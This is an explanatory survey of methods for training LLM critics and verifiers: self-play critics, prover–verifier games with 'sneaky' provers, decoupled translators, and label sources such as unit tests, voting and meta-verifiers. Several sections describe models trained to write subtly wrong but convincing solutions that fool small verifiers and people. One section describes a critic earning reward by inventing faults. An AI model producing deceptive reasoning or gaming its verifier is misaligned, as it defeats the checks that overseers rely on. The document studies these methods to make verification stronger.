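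R is the reward, and the baseline b is the average reward of all the samples, which depends on how the researchers mix the data. Half of the critic's samples contain right verdicts and half contain wrong ones, so b is 0 and the advantages are +1 and −1 before the penalty. The generator's samples come in equal thirds: rewrites that fail the validity check, real errors that the critic catches, and real errors that it misses. The last third gets a reward of +1 and the others get −1, so b is −1/3. A successful error therefore has an advantage of 4/3, and a failure of either kind has an advantage of −2/3. When Chen and colleagues left out the rewrites that fail the check, only 12.1% of the trained generator's rewrites were real errors, compared with 25.4% when they included them.

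The last term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the initial policy. Suppose the initial critic gives the verdict "incorrect" a probability of 60% and the new critic gives it 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. SPC sets β to 0.1, so the penalty is about 0.02, which is small compared with a reward of 1. The penalty weakly ties both models to what they learned from human-labelled natural errors, though Chen and colleagues included it to keep training stable. For the same reason, they added an imitation loss like the one from the first stage, with a weight of 0.15.

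The researchers also tested how best to choose the critic's samples. In the version they adopted, the critic writes four critiques of each real error and is trained on a pair of them, one right and one wrong. Both critiques address the same step, so the difference in reward must come from the critiques, not the step's difficulty. Pairing also leaves out errors that the critic catches in all four attempts or in none. After one round, the critic scored 76.8% on ProcessBench with paired samples and 75.0% without them.

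### Two short rounds

In round 1, the initial generator played the initial critic. The games produced 6,400 samples for the critic and 6,000 for the generator, and training on them gave the round 1 models. In round 2, the round 1 generator played the initial critic, because a first attempt with the stronger round 1 critic had made performance worse. This added 6,800 samples for the critic and another 6,000 for the generator. The researchers then trained the initial models on the combined data from both rounds.

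The final critic is therefore not a further-trained version of the round 1 critic. It learned from 13,200 samples, the total Chen and colleagues give in their presentation. All of its opponents' errors came from the initial generator or the generator after one update. The round 2 generator was not used to train it.

The generator improved over this short contest. The share of its rewrites that were real errors, measured with the smaller Qwen solver, rose from 21.5% to 25.4% and then 33.6%, so most attempts still failed to produce one. The initial critic missed 20.6% of the initial generator's real errors, 32.5% of the round 1 generator's, and 30.3% of the round 2 generator's.

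### Results on natural errors

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three collections of natural errors with human labels. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models. The PRM800K test set contains errors from the same GPT-4-based model whose errors both players were trained on in the first stage. The third collection, DeltaBench, comes from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). It contains long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which explore, reconsider and check their work at length before answering. Chen and colleagues used only DeltaBench's mathematics problems.

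Each test has equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. The scores below are percentages that average recall on correct steps and recall on wrong steps, so guessing would score about 50.

| Test | Original model | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 62.8 | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K | 52.8 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| DeltaBench | 48.2 | 54.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 |

Fine-tuning on human-labelled data accounts for much of the improvement. On PRM800K, it added 18.2 points and self-play added 4.8. The corresponding gains were 8.0 and 6.9 points on ProcessBench, and 6.7 and 5.6 on DeltaBench.

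Self-play also helped the critic outperform DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that had drafted its first critiques. That model scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, above the round 0 critic but below the critics of rounds 1 and 2. The final critic also beat GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, on all three tests. Chen and colleagues describe one case in which a solver wrongly decided that two equivalent expressions did not match. The round 0 critic agreed with the solver, but the round 2 critic recognised the equivalence and called the step a logical error.

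These scores are not comparable with the usual results on ProcessBench and DeltaBench. In ProcessBench's original task, a critic reads a whole solution and must find the first error or say that there is none. Chen and colleagues instead show the critic one step and everything before it, because they want it to catch mistakes while a solver is still working. Finding the first error is harder. On PRM800K, the critic accepts roughly 75% of correct steps and catches roughly 77% of wrong ones. At those rates, if its verdicts are independent, it has only about an 18% chance of accepting five correct steps in a row and then flagging a wrong sixth.

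Some ProcessBench problems may also have appeared in SPC's training. The contest draws its problems from PRM800K's training set, which includes 4,500 problems from MATH's test set, and ProcessBench uses problems from that test set too. Any overlap probably does not explain the gains, because scores also rose on the parts of ProcessBench that don't come from MATH. Between rounds 0 and 2, the score rose by 6.7 points on the MATH part, 6.2 on grade-school problems, and 8.7 and 6.0 on two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems.

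The ProcessBench results are good evidence that SPC learned more than its generator's particular errors. The mistakes in ProcessBench came from twelve other models trying to answer correctly, and the critic judged their steps better after training on deliberately inserted errors. But these models come from the Qwen and Llama families, as do the solvers in SPC's training, so their writing may resemble what the critic saw in training. Chen and colleagues also report only the combined score for ProcessBench, so it is unclear whether the critic caught more errors or raised fewer false alarms.

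### Guiding a solver's search

A critic can help a solver as well as grade its work. In SPC's search procedure, the solver writes one step at a time and the critic judges each one. If the critic accepts the step, the solver continues. Otherwise the solver rewrites it, up to five times, before moving on.

Chen and colleagues tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems that aren't in PRM800K's training set, and on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest. They also combined it with self-consistency, which here takes the most common answer from five attempts. Each cell below gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 and then on AIME.

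| Solver | Alone | With SPC | Vote of five | Vote of five with SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0 / 4.3 | 54.5 / 5.6 | 55.6 / 3.3 | 62.8 / 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 78.0 / 14.4 | 83.0 / 17.7 | 82.0 / 16.7 | 85.2 / 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7 / 53.8 | 92.3 / 52.6 | 92.2 / 70.0 | 94.0 / 73.3 |

SPC helped every solver on MATH500, including the reasoning model, whose long solutions differ from those SPC was trained on. Adding SPC to a vote raised the scores by 7.2, 3.2 and 1.8 points, with the smallest gain for the strongest solver. A process reward model of similar size, trained on PRM800K, did worse than SPC with the same kind of vote, reaching 60.4%, 84.6% and 91.8%.

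The AIME results are less certain because each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The Qwen solver went from 16.7% to 23.3% by solving two more problems. Without voting, SPC slightly lowered the reasoning model's score.

In this procedure, a false alarm makes the solver try again, but a missed error stays in the solution. A critic can therefore be useful even if it rejects many correct steps, as long as it eventually accepts a good one. The search results show that SPC's verdicts help with errors that solvers make naturally. They do not show how much self-play contributes, because the comparison leaves out the round 0 critic, which had learned only from human-labelled data.

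### Fewer false alarms but more missed errors

The combined scores on PRM800K and DeltaBench hide large changes in the two kinds of recall. The last row of the table below is 100% minus the initial generator's win rate. A win rate of 20.6% means the critic missed 20.6% of the generator's real errors and caught 79.4%.

| Share of steps judged correctly (%) | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
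| PRM800K, wrong steps | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
| PRM800K, correct steps | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| DeltaBench, correct steps | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| Initial generator's errors | 79.4 | 87.9 | Not reported |

On PRM800K, the final critic was better than the round 0 critic at both tasks. On DeltaBench, recall on wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, while recall on correct steps rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. DeltaBench has 771 steps of each kind, so the final critic missed about 86 more errors but raised about 172 fewer false alarms, which accounts for the whole gain in average recall.

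That is still a real improvement. The round 0 critic rejected more than half of the correct steps in DeltaBench, and precision on the balanced test rose from 54% to 62%. The critic also became better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, not just more willing to label steps correct. SPC's two recall figures added up to 109.9 before self-play and 121.0 after it, whereas those of a critic that flags steps at random add up to about 100, however many steps it flags.

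Real solutions contain a smaller share of wrong steps than this test does. Even in DeltaBench, for which He and colleagues selected solutions that were likely to contain errors, they found that only a minority of sections were erroneous. If one step in ten were wrong and the recall figures stayed the same, only about 16% of the steps flagged by the final critic would actually be wrong, up from 12% at round 0. The final critic misses more errors but raises fewer false alarms, which is more suitable for reviewing work than for producing scores that train another model.

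In round 1, the critic's recall rose by 8.5 points on the initial generator's errors and fell by 14.7 points on DeltaBench's errors, as one would expect if the critic were overfitting to the generator. But its recall on PRM800K's wrong steps also rose, by 11.9 points. The generator had learned its errors from PRM800K, so practice against it may have helped most with natural errors of a similar kind.

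The types of error may also differ. He and colleagues found that calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's errors but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's. Their categories include failures of reflection, in which a model reconsiders its work inadequately, but SPC's five error types do not include a separate one for these. Most of the critics they tested were best at recognising calculation errors and generally worst at recognising poor choices of strategy. A critic trained mainly on calculation errors could therefore perform much better on one model's work than on another's, but Chen and colleagues do not break down SPC's recall by type of error.

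Other explanations fit the DeltaBench results too. Long reasoning contains false starts and later corrections, which may make a wrong step of any type harder to recognise. Before any self-play, the round 0 critic caught fewer errors there than in the contest. Its initial 64.0% was also partly due to indiscriminate flagging, since it flagged 54.1% of the correct steps, and a critic that flags fewer steps will usually miss more errors. The training games included correct steps from the three solvers, and practice on these could have reduced false alarms even if the critic had learned nothing from the generator's errors. Chen and colleagues did not train a critic on the correct steps alone, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

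SPC thus gives evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a critic learns only its generator's errors from self-play. It gives less evidence about the effects of longer self-play, because the generator had little time to drift. The final critic had faced only two versions of it, one just trained to imitate natural errors and the other a single update later. Chen and colleagues have released the round 0 and round 2 critics with their training and test data, so other researchers could compare the two on errors from new sources.

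## Prover–verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a related contest at OpenAI for more rounds than the Self-Play Critic's two. They also attacked the verifiers with models that had taken no part in the verifiers' training. A prover is a generator that writes a whole solution and tries to get a verifier to accept it. Here, one large model plays both a helpful prover, rewarded for solutions that are right and convincing, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for solutions that are wrong and convincing. A much smaller verifier scores both provers' solutions.

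The researchers mainly wanted large models to write solutions that people can check easily, a property they call legibility. But the game also produces a verifier trained on deliberate errors and a model that writes those errors.

### The game of 2021

Prover–verifier games are based on interactive proofs from the theory of computation, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that a claim is true. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes both players neural networks. The prover always argues for "yes", while the verifier tries to give the correct answer, so they cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

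In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could examine only part of the grid, so it depended on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the position of the most convincing patch, which the verifier examined before answering "no".

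The verifier might still have learned to recognise some feature of the prover's messages instead of checking them. To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier, trained the prover further against it, and searched directly for messages that it would accept. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim. A verifier trained with an always-helpful prover accepted every false claim under the same attacks.

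The order of play matters too. Suppose half the claims are true and the prover has to choose its strategy first. Its loss is −ln v, where v is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the verifier can use the prover's messages to tell true claims from false ones, it might answer 0.99 to the true claims and 0.01 to the false ones, and the prover's average loss is about 2.3. If the messages are uninformative, the verifier's best answer is always 0.5, and the prover's loss falls to 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending nothing useful. If the verifier chooses first, it can decide to accept only claims it can confirm, and the prover then has to supply good evidence for the true ones.

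### Completeness, soundness and the equilibrium

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to school mathematics, where the prover has to find an answer as well as defend it. Let x be a problem and z a solution. The verifier gives z a score v(x, z) from 0 to 1, and c(x, z) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. The helpful prover writes the solution h(x), and the sneaky prover writes the solution s(x).

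Completeness means that the helpful prover's solution h(x) is always correct and scores 1. Soundness means that every wrong solution from any prover in the class under consideration scores 0. A sound verifier therefore has 100% recall on those provers' errors, and completeness rules out false alarms on the helpful prover's solutions.

The verifier's utility is

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

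Here E is an average over problems, and ℓ is a loss, such as cross-entropy, that reaches 0 only when the score equals c. If the verifier gives 0.9 to a correct helpful solution and 0.2 to a wrong sneaky one, its utility under cross-entropy is −½(0.105 + 0.223), or about −0.16. If the sneaky prover finds a wrong solution that scores 0.7, the utility drops to about −0.65.

The prover's utility is

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

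The second input to the reward r is 1 when the solution suits the prover's role, meaning a right answer from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover. Any solution that suits the role must earn more than any that does not, and among solutions that suit the role, those with higher scores must earn more.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are in a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the verifier moves first, and its choice of scoring rule takes into account the provers' best replies.

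The proof first shows that the verifier's loss at equilibrium must be 0, because a verifier that moves first can choose to be perfect, and a perfect verifier has a loss of 0 whatever the provers do. If the verifier still gave a positive score to some wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by writing that solution, so it would not be playing its best reply. A helpful prover with a wrong answer could likewise earn more by switching to a right one. Conversely, when completeness and soundness hold, no player gains by changing strategy.

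### Which provers the guarantee covers

This argument holds only if the sneaky prover can write any wrong solution, which no real model can do. In the notebook problem, suppose the sneaky prover can only misread the discount. A verifier that rejects those solutions has a loss of 0, even if it would accept a solution with a multiplication error. Neither player can improve, so they are in equilibrium. The verifier is sound against this prover but not against others.

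In their definition, Kirchner and colleagues deliberately require soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful prover, because that family writes the answers the verifier has to check. A critic that reviews work by people or by other companies' models needs soundness against a wider range of provers.

The theorem also assumes that a perfect verifier is available. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows by counterexample that the equivalence in the 2021 game can fail when the verifier may decide partly at random and sometimes accept a false claim. The paper restores the equivalence with a game of several messages in which the players' losses depend on the worst case instead of the average. This matters because a verifier can have a low average loss even if one kind of false claim fools it every time. However, worst-case loss is much harder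 to train for, and the paper's experiments used simpler methods.

Learning theory gives some idea of how much more data broader soundness requires. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) consider a learner choosing from N candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. To get an error rate of at most ε on solutions from the same source as its training data, with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs at most (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) labelled solutions. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 340. But this guarantee no longer holds if a solver keeps rewriting rejected steps until the verifier accepts one, because the solutions no longer come from the original source. A stronger goal is a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty reasoning. If a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only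 a random one, the number of examples needed for this goal can grow roughly in proportion to N rather than ln N.

Measurements of soundness have the same limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions before a smaller verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5. The verifier accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when the prompt told the prover that it faced a smaller model. As the paper notes, these rates cover two prompted strategies and do not bound how often a prover that adapts could succeed.

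### How a round of training works

Kirchner and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with known answers, and added 100,000 problems that ChatGPT generated. They split the problems in half, one half for training the prover and the other for training the verifier, so the verifier can't judge the prover's training solutions by recalling answers from its own training. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

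The rounds go as follows:

1. The untrained prover, called the base prover, writes several solutions to each of the verifier's problems. Some are wrong because of natural errors.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. Its loss for a pair is −ln σ(V(correct) − V(wrong)), where V is a score with no fixed range and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, and a gap of 3 gives 0.05. A small extra penalty keeps the scores near 0.
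3. The prover trains against this verifier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can move the policy. The prompt assigns the helpful or sneaky role at random. In the sneaky role, it asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
4. Solutions from the newly trained prover, in both roles, join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

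Both models restart from their initial weights each round, and only the verifier's data changes. The data mixes solutions from the base prover and from all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each source. Like AlphaGo's pool of old opponents, the mixture stops the verifier from forgetting earlier tricks. It also includes some of the base prover's natural errors in every round, so the verifier never trains on deliberate errors alone.

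The validity check only compares the final answer with the known correct answer. This is more reliable than inferring an error from a solver's attempts, but it misses bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### The two role-based rewards

The researchers compared two ways of combining correctness with the verifier's score. The Signed Relative Convincingness (SRC) reward takes a batch of the prover's solutions to one problem and subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average earns −1, whether or not its answer is correct. A solution above the average earns its adjusted score if its correctness matches the prover's role, and the negative of that score if it does not.

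Under the Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC) reward, a solution earns the verifier's raw score if its correctness matches the prover's role. Any other solution earns −2, which is lower than almost all verifier scores.

Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5.

| Final answer | Score | Score minus average | SRC reward | CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
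| Wrong | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

Both rewards rank the first solution highest, but they rank the second and third differently. Of those two, CGC scores the one with the wrong answer higher even though it is less convincing, while SRC scores the more convincing one higher even though its answer is right. SRC therefore breaks the theorem's first condition.

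SRC nevertheless worked better. Under CGC, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier did not rise steadily from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions split into two easily recognised styles.

### Attacks by new sneaky provers

With SRC, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. This might have been due to interference between the two roles, which shared one set of weights, rather than to a better verifier. The researchers therefore trained separate sneaky provers against the verifier from each of five rounds.

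One kind of attacker earned the SRC reward, a second earned the CGC reward, and a third earned the verifier's score regardless of correctness. The first two counted as successful if 95% of their answers were wrong and their wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third counted as successful if fewer than 20% of its answers were right.

The attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on verifiers from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, the SRC and score-only attackers still found weaknesses until round 4.

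These verifiers had learned more than how to catch the particular provers they trained against, since new provers with different rewards also struggled to fool them. But all the attackers came from the same model family and worked on the same kind of problem. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were far from complete, and attacks limited to 8,000 steps could miss a weakness that takes longer to find. In Go, new adversaries kept beating defenders that had learned to stop the earlier ones.

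One of their tests does involve natural errors. The helpful prover wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers assembled sets in which half were correct. They then checked how often the solution the verifier scored highest was correct, and this accuracy rose over the rounds. However, they tested each verifier on solutions from its own round's helpful prover, whose training had made its solutions easier to verify. The rise could therefore come from clearer solutions, a better verifier, or both.

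### The sneaky prover's errors

The sneaky solutions became more coherent as training went on. GPT-4 rated short portions of them, and the average rating rose while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. This pattern is consistent with a single flaw among otherwise sound steps.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the sneaky prover's errors change between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover finds Shawna's age correctly but multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication is now correct, but the prover used the wrong number from the problem.

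Not all the later errors are so plausible. Another high-scoring round 3 solution has to count the days from 1 November to 28 February. It gives November 11 days, then subtracts 11 from 28 and gets 14. Few people would make that mistake. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how common either kind of error was, but they do show that a small verifier can score a solution highly even when its error doesn't resemble a natural one.

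Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to supply errors for training critics, in place of the contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT, but they did not try it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a collection of flawed solutions with experts' notes. For one of its datasets, experts extensively revised the flawed solutions in the hope of covering kinds of error that adversarial training alone would miss.

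### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements about whether solutions were correct. They had at most 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

Training a prover only to get right answers made its solutions harder to judge. They grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions as when judging less heavily optimised ones. When the prover was trained with the prover–verifier game instead, people judged its solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the base prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

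The evidence about deliberate deception is weaker. People also became less accurate on sneaky solutions over the rounds, which suggests errors that fool a small model can fool people too. But this result comes from a pilot in which ten people had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain some of the decline, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

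### The legibility tax

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a prover trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put their accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

A similar tension between accuracy and legibility appears in newer models that were not trained with prover–verifier games. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models partial reasoning from 12 open reasoning models and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. More accurate reasoning models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh in usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first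 in usefulness, so a model can be both accurate and useful to weaker models.

In the 2024 game, the prover had to use the same written reasoning to find the answer and to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting these tasks between two models, one to solve the problem and another to rewrite its reasoning for the reader.

### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only to give right answers, then froze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution to make the reasoning convincing without changing the answer. A sneaky translator sees the solver's solution and the true answer, and writes a convincing case for a different answer. The verifier tries to tell right answers from wrong ones.

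This requires changing the definitions. Completeness now means only that the verifier accepts the translator's solution whenever its answer is right, so a solver that sometimes fails can still have a complete translator. Soundness applies to every possible wrong solution. Kim and Lee prove a matching theorem that the verifier-first equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and both properties hold. Like the earlier theorem, it needs players that can write or recognise anything.

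The practical reward resembles SRC, but when the solver is wrong, it oddly favours a fairly convincing version of the wrong answer over an unconvincing one. The faithful translator must keep the wrong answer, and it loses points for an above-average score. Training standardises the scores within each batch of four translations, so this loss can't exceed about 1.7 points, whereas a translation with a below-average score loses 2.

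The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model from Meta, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. After eight rounds, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems. The accuracies on 1,024 school mathematics problems were:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
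| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The decoupled game almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but this was the easier half of the task, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain, because Kim and Lee changed several details of the 2024 method and stopped it after four rounds. They add that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could by itself account for much of the gap.

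They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and their own example gives some reason for doubt. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. In round 8, the faithful translator writes that the library lent 42 books and then 126, and answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126. The two solutions differ only in their last line, so a verifier can tell which is right only by doing the addition itself.

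## Correct labels and an even contest as conditions for learning

A critic learns whatever its rewards reinforce, so each reward must be based on a correct label. The contest must also be close enough that each player sometimes wins. The prover–verifier games got correct labels by using problems with known answers. For the many tasks without known answers, researchers have tried several other ways to decide whether an error is real.

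### Known answers and unit tests

The simplest check is to compare a final answer with a known one, but the answer key may contain mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problems they generated with ChatGPT could have wrong answers, although verifiers trained on these problems were about as accurate as those trained on the original ones. The check also misses bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and it does not work for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

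For programs, unit tests do the same job. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to judge them. A program counts as correct if it passes every test. The model scores two of its programs side by side and is rewarded when its scores are close to the test results. On LiveCodeBench-v5, a set of programming problems, the trained model wrote 16 programs per problem and picked a correct one 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score one program at a time.

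Tests reveal a bug only if one of them triggers it. If a program crashes on an empty list and every test uses a non-empty list, the program counts as correct, and a critic that correctly flags the crash loses reward. Tests also can't show whether a programmer would ever write such a bug.

### Checking one claimed fault

A biography may state dozens of facts, and checking them all after every training step takes a lot of computation. *RLAC* (2025) describes a game in which the critic reads the generator's text and predicts one fault, such as a wrong date. For a program, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. An outside validator checks only that claim. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The generator is trained to be correct, so its errors arise naturally.

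Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if the output a, written for the instruction s, meets the requirement c, and 0 if it does not. The output is fully correct only if the minimum of R over all requirements is 1. A perfect critic would always name a failed requirement if there was one, so a single check would find this minimum. A real critic sometimes names a requirement that the output meets, and the output then earns full reward even if it contains other errors. The validator can correct the critic's false alarms, but it cannot detect errors that the critic never names.

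The game needs far fewer checks during training. With Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies, it used about 77,000 checks against Wikipedia, and 88.9% of the facts in the trained model's biographies were correct. A method that checked every fact used 439,000 checks and reached 86.7%. On programming benchmarks, the game averaged 56.6 points after 192,000 test runs in training, while the best competing method averaged 55.9 after 7.86 million.

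One experiment replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-4B was 61.9% before training, 60.7% after training with random verdicts, and 81.7% after training with real ones. So the model learned nothing useful from the contest without correct labels. Some errors in the labels were tolerable, since scores still rose in the programming experiments, which used an imperfect validator.

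### Labels from the models themselves

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does without a direct check of each step. Its system, GAR, trains a problem-solving model, the reasoner, alongside a critic called the discriminator. The discriminator first learns from an OpenAI model's judgements. During joint training, it reads the reasoner's work in short slices and labels each one as sound or unsound. The reasoner is rewarded for a correct final answer and for the share of slices that the discriminator accepts.

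The discriminator has two sources of reward. The first, an alignment reward, favours accepting slices from solutions that reach the correct final answer and rejecting slices from solutions that do not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this reward is noisy. If a solution of ten slices goes wrong at the seventh, the reward still favours rejecting the six sound slices before it. The second reward is for telling the reasoner's slices from slices of reference solutions, so it depends on who wrote a slice rather than whether the slice is correct.

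Such a reward can change a model's style. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator to recognise the reasoning of Google's Gemini, and trained the reasoner against that discriminator. Human experts could tell the reasoner's work from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing.

The reasoner nevertheless got better at mathematics. A seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 54.0% to 61.3% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning on final answers alone gave 56.3%, and adding a frozen discriminator gave 58.6%. A discriminator that kept learning brought the reasoner to 59.4% with only the alignment reward and to 60.2% with only the reward for recognising the source. The discriminator's verdicts therefore helped the reasoner, but these scores do not measure how many wrong slices the discriminator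 caught.

Other researchers do without known answers. A solver attempts a problem many times, and its most common answer becomes the label. This works surprisingly well, even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a solver tries the notebook problem ten times. It answers $46 three times, the correct $36 once, and gives six different wrong answers in the other attempts. The label is then $46. The three $46 answers are wrongly rewarded and the correct answer is wrongly denied a reward, but the other six wrong answers rightly receive none, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

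However, training on these rewards makes the solver answer $46 more often. Once it answers $46 nine times and $36 once, all ten rewards are wrong. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they trained a small Qwen model by voting alone, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%.

Their remedy is to use the same model as a verifier. It judges up to eight of the solutions that reached the most common answer, and the problem stays in training only if more than half of them pass. The verifier also learns from the vote, treating the most common answer as correct and the least common as wrong. With this filter, the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%, and the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%.

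The verifier learned something beyond the vote, even though the model was improving its own labels. A larger Qwen model's accuracy in judging its own solutions to MATH500 problems rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. By the end of training, however, the small model's verifier still rejected just under half of the wrong solutions, up from 22%, and wrongly rejected about 5% of the correct ones. The errors most likely to survive this filter are those that the model makes consistently and also fails to recognise, and they enter training as correct answers.

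### Checking the critic's findings

A critic can also give the right verdict for an invented reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in training a critic of mathematical proofs, which it calls a verifier. The critic lists a proof's faults and scores the proof 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is an expert's. If the expert had given a proof 0, the critic could earn full reward by inventing a fault and scoring the proof 0.

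They therefore used examples supplied by experts to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the faults the critic lists are real and justify its score. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, so they could overstate the improvement if the critic had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

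The team used the same two skills to label new proofs automatically. The critic analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a fault. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives review, the proof gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

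Repeating the analysis helps with flaws that the critic detects only some of the time. If one analysis has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight independent analyses will find it. But if the critic never detects the flaw, the proof still gets a score of 1, and the next round of training trains the critic to score such proofs as sound. A contest that relied on this procedure could make the critic's blind spots permanent.

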